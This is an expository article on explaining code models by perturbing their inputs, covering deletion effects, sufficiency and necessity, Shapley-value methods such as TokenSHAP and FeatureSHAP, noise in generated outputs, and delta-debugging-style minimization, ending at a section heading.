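# Explaining code models by changing their input: ablation, mutation and counterfactual methods

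## What code models predict and how changing the input can explain it

A code model is a neural network that takes source code, or a request for code, and returns a prediction about that code or newly generated text. Programmers use these models to name functions, find bugs, summarize unfamiliar code and write new programs. The models compute their output using millions or billions of learned parameters, and developers cannot tell from inspecting them which lines of the program led to the output.

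One family of explanation methods changes a model's input but not its parameters. A researcher edits the program, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Any deliberate change to the input is a perturbation. An ablation removes or blanks out part of the program, and a mutation replaces or rewrites part of it. A counterfactual explanation is a small, plausible change to the program that changes the model's prediction. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the logic of this approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference (take one factor away, hold the rest fixed, see whether the effect remains) and show that 26 published explanation methods follow it.

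### Five tasks

In method naming, the model receives the body of a method (a function belonging to a class) and predicts the method's name. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) trained a model for this task on 14 million methods. For a method that copies an array in reverse order, the model gives `reverseArray` a probability of 77%. A tool built on such a model can flag methods whose names do not fit what they do.

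Variable-misuse detection is the task of finding places where the programmer used the wrong variable but one of the right type, so the code still compiles. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, defined the task as choosing the correct variable for a given slot from all those that could legally go there. Their model found a real case in RavenDB, an open-source database. The test code fetched two objects, `clazz` and `first`, and then checked `clazz` for a null value twice, when the second check should have been on `first`. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, use a version of the task in which the model has to point to both the faulty token and a token that holds the correct variable.

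A vulnerability detector labels a piece of code as vulnerable or not. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) explain that a developer who cannot tell why the model flagged the code may dismiss a real vulnerability, or may believe the warning and still not know what to repair.

The two remaining tasks have open-ended outputs. Code summarization turns a program into a short description in ordinary language, and code generation turns a description into a program. These outputs can change in many small ways at once, which makes it harder to judge whether a perturbation has altered them.

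### How the models read a program

The following Java method swaps the values of its two parameters. The comments are for the reader and are not part of the model's input.

```
void f(int a, int b) {    // signature
    int temp = a;         // statement 1
    a = b;                // statement 2
    b = temp;             // statement 3
}
```

With the real name hidden behind `f`, code2vec names this method `swap` with a probability of 95.47%, as *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020) reports. The smallest units of the program are its tokens, of which it has 24:

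```
void | f | ( | int | a | , | int | b | ) | {
int | temp | = | a | ;
a | = | b | ;
b | = | temp | ;
}
```

A parser groups the tokens into a syntax tree, with statements and expressions as nodes. In simplified form:

```
Method f
├── Parameter: int a
├── Parameter: int b
└── Block
    ├── Declaration: int temp
    │   └── a
    ├── Assignment
    │   ├── a
    │   └── b
    └── Assignment
        ├── b
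        └── temp
```

Models differ in which of these forms they take in.

- code2vec reads a method as an unordered collection of paths through the syntax tree, each running from one leaf up to a common ancestor and down to another leaf. For statement 2, one path leads from `a` up to the assignment and down to `b`.
- A graph network starts from the syntax tree and adds edges for the order of tokens and the flow of data, so that the `temp` in statement 3 connects directly to the place in statement 1 where the program last wrote to it. Each node then repeatedly updates its own vector of numbers from those of its neighbors.
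- CodeBERT, which Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, introduced, reads a sequence of tokens and uses the context on both sides of each one. It learns partly by filling in blanked-out tokens, 15% of them at a time, and then goes through further training for a particular task.
- A large language model takes the request and any accompanying code as one sequence of tokens and produces its output token by token, each on the basis of those before it.

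These differences limit what a researcher can change in the input. Deleting edges is possible with a graph network but not with CodeBERT, whose input has none. code2vec needs a program that parses, while a model that reads plain tokens accepts almost any string.

### Notation and four questions

Let M be a model, P a program and M(P) the prediction that M returns for P. The score of a prediction is the probability that M gives it. When M is code2vec and P is the method above, M(P) is `swap` and its score is 0.9547. A wrong prediction can be explained too, because the explanation is of what the model did. Let S be a part of P, from a single token to several statements, and let P∖S, read "P without S", be what remains of P after S is removed. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) defines this removal exactly for statements. It finds the subtree of each statement in S in the syntax tree of P,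 cuts it out, and turns the remaining tree back into source text.

Someone who wants to know which part of P "matters" to the prediction could be asking any of four things:

1. Which part, kept alone, still yields the prediction?
2. Which part can the program not lose without losing the prediction?
3. How much does each part contribute to the score?
4. What small change to the program would reverse the prediction?

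Sufficiency answers question 1 and necessity answers question 2. Wang and colleagues define both by a single query to the model:

- S is sufficient if M(S) = M(P).
- S is necessary if M(P∖S) ≠ M(P).

In real models, part of the input can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Wang and colleagues give the example of a method that adds an item to a list and then writes the message "Add item;" to a log. A graph-based model correctly names the method `addItem`. The model predicts the same name from the log statement alone, so the statement is sufficient. When only that statement is deleted, the model still predicts `addItem` and its five highest scores barely change, so the statement is not necessary. Someone who tested only for sufficiency would have mistaken the log statement for the reason behind the prediction.

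The definition of sufficiency is weak because it tests S in only one setting, with the rest of the program absent. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal et al. (2020) require more: S is sufficient only if the prediction holds whatever the rest of the input is. Few parts of a real input would meet this standard, so they also define degrees of sufficiency and necessity. The degree of sufficiency is the share of settings in which the prediction stays the same when S is held fixed. The degree of necessity, in its simplest form, is the share of cases in which changing only S changes the prediction. The code surrounding S can vary in a practically unlimited number of ways, whereas anyone can check the one-query definitions.

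Question 3 calls for an attribution, a number for each part that states its share in the prediction. A part can have a share without being either sufficient or necessary. Mothilal and Tan illustrate this with a model that has three yes-or-no inputs and predicts 1 when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5.

Suppose all three inputs equal 1, so the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and reverses the prediction, so x₁ is necessary. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves 0.5, which is still enough, so x₂ is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because alone it supplies only 0.1, but it still contributes to the sum. An input's contribution and its necessity can also differ on real data. On two datasets about income and credit, Mothilal and Tan took the three inputs that standard attribution methods ranked highest. They found more ways to reverse the prediction by changing the other inputs than by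 changing any of those three.

### Two invented models

Two invented toy models illustrate the difficulty. Each checks a program for two cues, A and B, such as a function call and a variable name, and returns either a particular label or no label. The either-cue model predicts the label if at least one cue is present, while the both-cue model predicts it only if both are. The label's score is 1 when the model predicts it and 0 otherwise.

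| Cue A | Cue B | Either-cue model | Both-cue model |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no label | no label |
| present | absent | label | no label |
| absent | present | label | no label |
| present | present | label | label |

Both models predict the same label for a program that contains both cues, A and B. In the either-cue model, each cue is sufficient for that prediction but not necessary, because the model would still predict the label from the other cue alone. In the both-cue model, each cue is necessary but not sufficient.

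A researcher who only deletes one cue at a time will conclude that cue A is irrelevant to the either-cue model and indispensable to the both-cue model, while a researcher who only keeps one cue at a time will conclude the reverse. Both have measured correctly. They disagree because "Which part matters?" has no single answer until we replace it with one of the four questions.

### Three choices in every method

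Whatever the question, the researcher must decide three things: what unit to change, how to change it, and what counts as the same output. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool whose splitter, modifier and comparator correspond to these decisions. Methods that produce attributions also need a rule for combining many comparisons into one number per unit, and Covert and colleagues count that rule among the choices that define a method.

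The unit can be a character, a token, a statement, a node of the syntax tree, an edge of a program graph, or a larger feature such as one sentence of a request. Smaller units give finer explanations but require far more queries, because a program with n units has 2ⁿ possible selections of units to keep. The swap method has 16,777,216 possible selections of tokens but only 8 of body statements. A prompt of 200 tokens is too long to test exhaustively, and Vitale and colleagues note that grouping the tokens into 8 features reduces the number of combinations to 256.

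The operation can delete, mask, replace or rename part of the code. Deleting statement 3 of the swap method leaves a valid method that no longer swaps anything, while deleting the semicolon after statement 2 leaves text that does not parse. Masking puts a neutral blank in place of a token. Replacing `temp` with `a` in statement 3 gives a valid program with a plausible bug. Renaming `temp` to `t` in both places is a semantics-preserving change because the method does exactly what it did before. If the output changes after a rougher edit, such as deleting the semicolon or masking a token, the missing code may be the cause, or the model may be reacting to an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data.

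The simplest way to test whether a classifier's prediction has stayed the same is to compare the predicted labels. Rabin and colleagues use this test, but it can miss large changes in the model's confidence. In one of their cases, they gradually removed code from a method that code2vec names `onCreate`. The predicted name never changed, but its score fell from 1.0 to 0.46 at one stage, so the code removed up to that point accounted for about half of the model's confidence.

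Two generated texts seldom match word for word, so researchers measure how similar they are. For generated code, Vitale and colleagues use CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax trees and data flow. For summaries, they use BERTScore, which compares meaning through learned representations of the words. Companies that run closed models offer, at best, log-probabilities for a few likely tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families offer users none, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Without log-probabilities, a researcher can compare only the generated text.

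| Work | Unit | Operation | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin and colleagues | character or token | delete | predicted label |
| Wang and colleagues | statement, then expression | delete, then rewrite | predicted label |
| Cito and colleagues | token, changed consistently wherever it recurs | mask and replace | predicted label, which has to change |
| Vitale and colleagues | block of code or segment of a request | delete | similarity of the generated text |

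### Why not read the attention weights?

Most of these models already contain numbers that look like an explanation. An attention mechanism gives each part of the input a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses them to form a weighted average. In code2vec, the average is over syntax-tree paths. Alon and colleagues present the weights as a way to interpret the model. In their example, a method they call `contains`, the path from the list of elements to the statement `return true` receives the largest weight, 0.23, and that path captures much of what the method does. *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) likewise treats attention as a reasonable way to explain CodeBERT. Reading the weights takes one run of the model, while perturbation may take thousands.

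A large attention weight need not mean a large effect on the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks for text, an older design than the transformers behind CodeBERT and large language models. They deleted one word at a time and compared the ranking of words by effect with the ranking by attention. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement, the averages for their datasets lay between 0.05 and 0.44. They also found very different weights that gave practically the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste" and an alternative set was highest on "was", but the prediction was the same.

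A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), disputes the conclusion drawn from the second result. It argues that finding another set of weights with the same output does not show that the original set is false, and it offers a diagnostic network as a separate test of whether learned weights carry useful information. This is a fair objection to the argument from alternative weights, but it gives less support to using attention to rank parts by their effect, which the deletion experiment measured.

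Evidence from code models is mixed but leans the same way. Rabin and colleagues found that code2vec's attention corresponds only poorly to the tokens it needs for its predictions. Cito and colleagues, however, cite AutoFocus, a 2019 tool by Bui, Yu and Jiang, whose tests found attention scores highly correlated with the effect of deleting statements. Transformers also raise the problem of which weights to read. The 2022 work on pre-trained code models kept its six layers of attention separate, which gives six sets of weights per prediction. *LEANCODE* (2025) reports that averages of CodeBERT's general self-attention do not reflect the attention that the model uses for code search or summarization. A large weight also adds little if the vector it multiplies is tiny. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, found that a measure that includes both CodeBERT's weights and these vectors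 captures the syntax of Java and Python better than the weights alone.

The largest recent comparison of attention with removal effects used language models answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, not code models. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts and recorded the change in log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. Attention patterns were very similar across five open models. For the median pair, one model's pattern accounted for 90% of the variation in the other's. But for the median pair, attention in one model accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in another model's removal effects. The highest figure for any pair, across three ways of combining the attention weights, was 6.3%. These low figures may partly reflect the fact that attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence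 can raise or lower the log-odds. Even so, attention seems too weakly related to the output to replace removing sentences and measuring the effect.

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) compared 12 ways of calculating which parts of a request a code-generating model attends to, and perturbation-based methods best matched what programmers attended to. This is stronger evidence that these methods are useful to readers than that they are accurate, because a model may well rely on things that no programmer would look at. The main practical reason to use them is that users of a closed model can't see its attention weights but can always send it a changed input. Comparing the outputs shows how they depend on the input, but doesn't fully explain the computation in between.

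### Explanation and attack

Adversarial attacks also use small edits that change a model's output, with the aim of making the model get it wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example in which code2vec correctly names a method `factorial`, but when they swap only the two operands of a multiplication, none of its top five predictions is close. The swap doesn't change the method's result, so `factorial` is still the right name.

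Cito and colleagues separate the two activities by what happens to the correct answer. Let P′ be the changed program and G the ground truth, the answer that a competent human would give. A counterfactual explanation in their sense meets three conditions:

1. M(P) ≠ M(P′): the prediction changes.
2. G(P) ≠ G(P′): the correct answer changes too.
3. P′ is natural, meaning that it could have come from the same distribution as the programs the model learned from.

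An attack must meet condition 1 and the opposite of condition 2, but it need not meet condition 3. In the swap method, changing `b = temp` to `b = a` stops the method from swapping, so a new name would be appropriate. The edit would then point to the line that the prediction `swap` depended on. If renaming `temp` to `t` changed the prediction, the model would have made an error on one of two equivalent programs.

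Condition 2 is hard to check because no algorithm has access to G. Cito and colleagues therefore assume that the model is accurate on natural programs, so a natural edit that changes the prediction will usually change the correct answer too. This assumption is weakest for unreliable models, whose users most need explanations. Cito and colleagues make some use of the failures. If a counterfactual makes no sense to a developer, because the edit plainly should not have affected the answer, they infer that the original prediction was probably wrong.

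The two therefore differ in their purpose and in the correct answer, though the edit itself may look the same. A harmless renaming that changes a prediction is useless as advice on how to repair the code, but it gives someone studying the model good evidence that the prediction depended on a name.

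## Scoring each part of a program by removing it

The most direct way to measure how much each part of a program contributes to a prediction is to delete the parts one at a time. With statements as the unit, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the whole program P. Record the prediction and its score.
2. Delete one statement, s.
3. Run the model on P∖s and record the score that it now gives to the original prediction, even if it has come to prefer another.
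4. Restore s and repeat with the next statement.

The effect of s is the drop in the score:

effect(s) = score(P) − score(P∖s)

If deleting s lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect of s is 0.3. A negative effect means the model became more confident without s. Scoring a program with n statements takes n + 1 queries, so the three-statement swap method takes four.

### AutoFocus

Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019), in *AutoFocus*, used deletion to test whether attention weights could stand in for these effects. They collected 1,023 Java programs that implement ten sorting algorithms and trained a graph network on about 70% of them to recognize the algorithm. The network classified 200 test programs with 85% accuracy. Its last layer gives every node of the program graph an attention weight, and a statement's attention score is the sum of its nodes' weights.

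Bui and colleagues then deleted statements from each test program and correlated the changes in the model's score with the attention scores. The correlation averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the match was close for many programs and weak for some. They concluded that attention scores are a sound basis for interpreting the network and for highlighting code in an editor.

They define the change as the new score minus the old one, δ(s) = c(P∖s) − c(P), so a statement that the model relies on gets a negative value. Yet they write that a higher δ may indicate a more important statement. Taken literally, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that the model's confidence rose when the statements it attended to most were removed. They probably correlated attention with the drop in score or with the absolute change, but they do not state which.

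Statement size may also explain part of the correlation. Deleting a loop deletes everything nested in it, and the loop's attention score is a sum over its contents. A loop that makes up most of a method will therefore tend to have both a high attention score and a large effect when deleted, whether or not attention tracks importance line by line. Bui and colleagues also always tracked the score of the correct algorithm, so for the roughly 15% of programs that the network misclassified, they measured changes in the score of a label it did not predict.

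Liu, Jabre and colleagues at Meta later used attention for a similar purpose in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026). They took a large language model that estimates whether a code change will cause an outage, and highlighted the two blocks of changed lines with the most attention. These blocks made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average, and covered the lines that experts blamed for real outages 53.85% of the time. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that attention reveals why the model gave its score. Their test shows that the highlights help a reviewer find faults, but not that the prediction depended on the highlighted lines.

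### Tokens that move the score in either direction

Deleting code often raises a model's confidence. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) looked for "distractors", which are tokens whose removal changes the score by at least 0.1 while the prediction stays the same. With code2seq, a relative of code2vec that produces a method's name piece by piece, removing the keywords `throw` and `new` from one method lowered the score of its predicted name from 0.86 to 0.75. In another method, removing the variable name `otherCast` and the dot after it raised the score from 0.32 to 0.44.

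They tested seven models on 1,000 programs per dataset. The table gives the share of programs in which at least one removal changed the score by 0.1 or more.

| Task | Model | Score rose | Score fell | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | recurrent network | 42.1% | 43.5% | 46.1% |
| Vulnerability detection | convolutional network | 32.2% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| Method naming | code2vec | 46.2% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
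| Method naming | code2seq | 44.9% | 72.7% | 74.8% |
| Variable misuse | recurrent network | 85.0% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| Variable misuse | transformer | 79.8% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Code search | CodeBERT | 28.5% | 34.4% | 46.9% |

The changes that passed the threshold averaged about 0.2 in both directions. The largest were a rise of 0.72 and a fall of 0.74, both with code2vec.

The definition of "distractor" includes tokens whose removal lowers the score, even though these are useful evidence and don't mislead the model. Rabin and colleagues removed tokens in groups from programs they had already shortened, so each change in score depends on the whole group and the code left at that stage, and doesn't show the effect of a single token in the original program. The most frequent distractors included `if`, `return`, `=` and the semicolon. These are also among the most common tokens in any program,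 so we can learn little from their place on the list without comparing it with how often they occur.

### Where one-at-a-time deletion goes wrong

The two toy models show a more basic problem. When a program contains both cues, the procedure gives each cue an effect of 0 in the either-cue model, even though the prediction depends only on those cues. In the both-cue model, it gives each cue an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2 even though the model's total score is only 1.

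Real code, such as the `addItem` method with its log message, can be redundant in the same way. Adding one part at a time to an empty program has the opposite problem, because it misses parts that work only together. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, describe this failure in code completion, where a tool retrieves snippets from other files to help a model fill a gap. An interface declaration may be useless alone but decisive alongside the code that implements it, so a tool that scores each snippet separately will discard the declaration.

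### Shapley values

Scoring a part more fairly requires considering it alongside different combinations of the other parts. Lloyd Shapley worked out how to do this in 1953 for the game theory problem of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts of the program and the payoff is the model's score.

Let N be the set of all n parts, and let v(S) be the score of the original prediction when only the parts in S are present. Start with no parts and add them one at a time in some order. Each part's contribution is the change in the score at the moment of its arrival:

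v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of parts that arrived before part i. The contribution depends on the order, so we average it over all n! possible orders. The result is the Shapley value of part i.

Many orders give the same S, which allows a shorter formula. The parts in S can arrive in |S|! different orders before i, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 parts in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after it. Hence

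φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that does not contain i.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, set out three properties that make this average attractive:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the score of the full program and that of the empty one. In any single order the changes add up to this difference, so their averages do too.
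- **Symmetry.** Two parts that make the same contribution to every selection get the same value.
- **Null player.** A part that never changes the score gets zero.

One-at-a-time deletion has the second and third properties but not the first. Naudot and colleagues prove this with an example identical to the both-cue model.

Two cues can be added in only two orders. In the either-cue model, whichever cue is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. In the both-cue model, the first cue adds nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. In both models, each cue raises the score by 1 in one order and by 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, ½.

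| Procedure | Either-cue model (A, B) | Both-cue model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one cue from the full program | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Add one cue to an empty program | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Shapley values divide the credit sensibly in both cases, but they make the two models look alike. A developer who sees "½ each" can't tell whether removing one cue would reverse the prediction, a question that one-at-a-time deletion answers correctly for both models. The averaging has discarded the difference. It can be recovered from the same queries by calculating how far the joint effect of the cues exceeds the sum of their separate effects:

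v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

This is −1 for the either-cue model, where the cues duplicate each other, and +1 for the both-cue model, where they depend on each other.

With more parts, Shapley values can show contributions that deletion misses. Mothilal and Tan's model with three inputs predicts 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5. Deletion gives x₁ an effect of 1 and the other two inputs 0. Adding x₁ changes the prediction to 1 whenever at least one other input was added before it, which happens in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is ⅔. Adding x₂ changes the prediction only in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, so its value is ⅙, as is that of x₃ by symmetry.

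### The cost, and how sampling reduces it

An exact calculation for n parts needs the score of every selection of parts, which takes 2ⁿ queries if the implementation stores and reuses each result. Naudot and colleagues calculate that a direct implementation, which queries the model again for each term of the formula, needs n × 2ⁿ. For ten parts, that is 1,024 queries with stored results and 10,240 without, compared with 11 for one-at-a-time deletion.

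The usual remedy is to draw some of the orders or selections at random and average over those. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for the tokens of a prompt to a large language model. Since a generated answer has no single label, v(S) is the similarity between the answer to the shortened prompt and the answer to the full one. Similarity depends on which words the two answers contain, with rarer words counting for more. TokenSHAP always includes the n prompts that lack exactly one token, and adds random selections according to a "sampling ratio". A token's value is the average similarity over the prompts that contain it minus the average over those that do not.

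This last step departs from Shapley's formula, which gives different weights to selections of different sizes. In Mothilal and Tan's model, plain averages over all eight selections give ¾, ¼ and ¼, which add up to 1.25. TokenSHAP rescales its values afterwards, but here that gives ⅗, ⅕ and ⅕ rather than the Shapley values of ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

The departure matters more when the sampling ratio is 0, so that only the prompts with one missing token remain. The rule then reduces to

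φᵢ = effect(i) − average effect of the other tokens

which ranks the tokens exactly as one-at-a-time deletion does. Both toy models get zero for each cue, since the two effects are equal in each model. At this setting, the method has Shapley's name but none of the protection against redundancy that was the reason for using his formula.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.017 with random scores and 0.019 when a language model guessed each word's importance. TokenSHAP did better, but the test is noisy, since even random scores produced a gap.

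Huo and colleagues save queries in another way, by querying the model only once for each retrieved snippet and recording how much that snippet alone changes the log-probability of the correct completion. To estimate the value of any combination of snippets, they add up the separate changes and pass the sum through an S-shaped curve, so that further helpful snippets count for less and less. With ten snippets, a computer can estimate the values of all 1,024 combinations almost instantly and calculate exact Shapley values from these estimates.

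The formula accounts for redundancy and conflict, but it cannot detect when two snippets are useful only together. In the both-cue model, neither cue changes anything alone, so the formula would score every combination zero. Huo and colleagues therefore run the real model on a short list of promising combinations, including some pairs and triples, and keep the best. They want to choose useful context, so they measure support for the correct completion, even if the model would have written something else.

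### FeatureSHAP

FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues published in December 2025, adapts TokenSHAP to software engineering by scoring larger units. It works in four steps.

1. **Split the input.** If the input is a request in ordinary language, GPT-4.1-mini cuts it into meaningful segments, such as the task, a constraint or the required output. The tool checks that the segments, joined in order, reproduce the request exactly. If the input is code, a parser separates the method's signature from its top-level statements.
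2. **Query the model on subsets.** The tool deletes different combinations of these features and asks the model for a new output each time.
3. **Compare the outputs.** It measures the similarity of each new output to the original one, using CodeBLEU for code and BERTScore for summaries.
4. **Calculate the attributions.** It combines the similarities into one number per feature and scales the numbers to add up to 1.

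In one example, GPT-4.1-nano summarized a Python method called `create_instance` as creating a compute instance and waiting for the operation to finish. FeatureSHAP gave 45.53% of the attribution to the method's signature and 0% to a line that reads the operation's name. The scores indicate that the model drew much of its summary from the method's name and parameters.

#### The test with irrelevant features

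Vitale and colleagues checked the attributions by inserting an irrelevant feature. In one version of the test, the feature was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves. In a harder version, it came from another task in the same benchmark. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed identical, character for character, and then measured how much attribution the inserted feature received, which should ideally be zero.

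They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, along with GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows the range of average attributions across the four models.

| Task | Inserted feature | FeatureSHAP | Random scores | Scores guessed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | nonsense | 0.010–0.029 | 0.161–0.180 | not tested |
| Code summarization | nonsense | 0.017–0.049 | 0.173–0.194 | not tested |
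| Code generation | from another task | 0.009–0.025 | 0.146–0.170 | 0.014–0.028 |
| Code summarization | from another task | 0.017–0.035 | 0.163–0.190 | 0.022–0.031 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 in every case. It clearly beat random scores, but its lead over GPT-5-mini was small, and its average was lower than GPT-5-mini's in only five of the eight comparisons. GPT-5-mini read only the prompt and the output and never queried the model under study, but a sentence from the wrong task is easy to spot by reading.

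The way Vitale and colleagues chose the cases further weakens the test. They kept a prompt only if the output was the same with and without the inserted feature, which is the same comparison that one-at-a-time deletion makes. With repeatable outputs, deletion would therefore have given the inserted feature an effect of exactly zero in every case they kept. The test can expose a method that gives credit to irrelevant text, but it can't show that FeatureSHAP improves on deletion, the simplest alternative, which was not among the baselines. It also can't show whether the other features received the right shares of credit.

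It is unclear how much the evaluated version differed from plain deletion, because Vitale and colleagues describe two incompatible calculations. They report setting the sampling ratio to 0, which makes TokenSHAP remove only one feature at a time. But they also write that they left out prompts with more than 12 features because exact Shapley values require all combinations of features.

#### The survey

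Vitale and colleagues also showed explanations to 37 people from their academic network. About 18 were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. Each person rated six examples, three of generated code and three of summaries, from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for faithfulness, meaning that the highlighted parts were the ones that mattered most to the model. The median was 4 for both, and most ratings lay between 3 and 5. For one of the code generation examples, the median for faithfulness was 3.

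The participants could not observe what the model relied on, so they could judge only whether the highlights matched their own view of what mattered. Their ratings for faithfulness therefore measure plausibility. The ratings for usefulness are more direct evidence. However, no group did the same work without highlights, so we do not know whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. One participant feared accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

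### Scoring the original output again

FeatureSHAP has the model generate a new output after every deletion. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can instead keep one output fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the shortened input. In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. They deleted one word of a rule at a time and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the whole script.

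Their main finding is that models trained for the same task can depend on different words. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters in three ways and compared the resulting attributions on 79 rules. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The two methods that train only a small set of additional parameters produced fairly similar patterns, with a similarity of 0.451. The similarity between either of these methods and training all the parameters was only about 0.29.

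Scores also differed between larger and smaller models. For a rule about car parks, only the model with 22 billion parameters gave a high score to the required height of 2.2 metres. This comparison is weaker because it covers only 15 rules and the smallest model came from a different family than the other two.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scoring the original output measures how strongly the input supports it, whereas generating a new output shows how the model would have behaved without part of the input. A language model predicts each token from the input and the tokens before it. When we score a fixed script, those earlier tokens come from the original script and may supply information that we deleted from the request. A word in the request can then look unimportant even though the model would have written a different script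 without it.

Nguyen also warns against giving those earlier tokens a share of the attribution and then concluding that the request hardly mattered. In an experiment on 120 questions, a gradient-based method gave 29% of the attribution to the model's own tokens and 25% to the question. Those figures measure how much each part helped to predict the next token, not how much it contributed to the answer as a whole. Experimenting with these tokens is still useful for other purposes. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026), for example, presents a tool that lets a user replace one generated token and watch the rest of the program change.

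### Measuring the noise

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce different programs. If we delete a sentence from the request and the output changes, the deletion may not be the cause. Vitale and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, but most people do not use models that way.

The remedy is to run the unchanged prompt several times first. The variation among these outputs is the noise, and a deletion has an effect only to the extent that it adds to this variation:

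effect(s) = average similarity among the unchanged runs − average similarity between the unchanged runs and the runs without s

Suppose five programs generated from the same request have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other, and programs generated after deleting one sentence from the request have an average similarity of 0.78 to those five. Measured against a perfect match of 1, the deletion seems to have an effect of 0.22, but 0.20 of that is noise, because the original five programs already differ from each other by that much.

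*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses such a design to find which component of a prompt most affects a model's answer. One puzzle asks how many hours two people need to complete a jigsaw. The model answered 1 in all five runs on the unchanged prompt. When the component requiring a conversion to hours was removed, the answers were mostly 60, the number of minutes, and none was 1. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but five runs are too few to detect small effects reliably. If removing a component changes the answer in 45% of runs, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no change in five.

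Noise can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the total. They add up because each v(S) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Naudot and colleagues point out that if the program queries the model again each time, the two results may differ and the sum is no longer exact. Storing the first result restores the sum, but it treats one random output as the model's fixed behavior. Averaging several runs for each selection and reusing the stored average avoids both problems, but it multiplies an already large amount of computation.

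For coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, the natural score is whether the finished code works, which also varies from run to run. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) removed one part at a time from skill files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. It estimated the uncertainty of each part's effect by recalculating the effect on many random resamples of the results. Across 20 combinations of model and project, only the lists of things to avoid reliably helped agents complete tasks. Example code had an average effect near zero, but it helped DeepSeek and Qwen models and hurt Claude Sonnet.

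An effect near zero can also come from the choice of tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varied how two agents received background files about a project, in 291 runs on 17 real tasks, and found no measurable difference in how often the code was correct. The data could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Many of the tasks could not have revealed a difference, because an agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task will do so with or without the file. The tasks that an agent solved only some of the time were different for each agent, so a researcher has to find them by running each agent on the unchanged input before deleting anything.

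## Shrinking a program while the prediction stays the same

A researcher can keep deleting code as long as the prediction stays the same and then examine what is left, rather than scoring every part. This reduced program is sufficient for the prediction and is often only a few tokens long.

### From crash reports to predictions

Software testers were shrinking the inputs that caused failures long before anyone applied the method to code models. In July 1999, the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. A report might include a very long web page when only a small part of it caused the crash. Netscape, the company behind the browser, asked volunteers to cut the reports down by hand and offered small rewards, such as a T-shirt signed by the engineers.

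Zeller and Hildebrandt automated this work with an algorithm called delta debugging (*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, 2002). In one example, printing an 896-line web page crashed Mozilla. The algorithm took 57 tests to reduce the page to `<SELECT>`, the opening tag of a selection list.

Adapting the algorithm to a code model requires changing only the test. After each deletion, the researcher checks whether the model still returns M(P), rather than whether the browser still crashes. Rabin and colleagues did this in SIVAND, the tool behind their 2021 results. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) independently did the same for vulnerability detectors.

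### The algorithm on eight tokens

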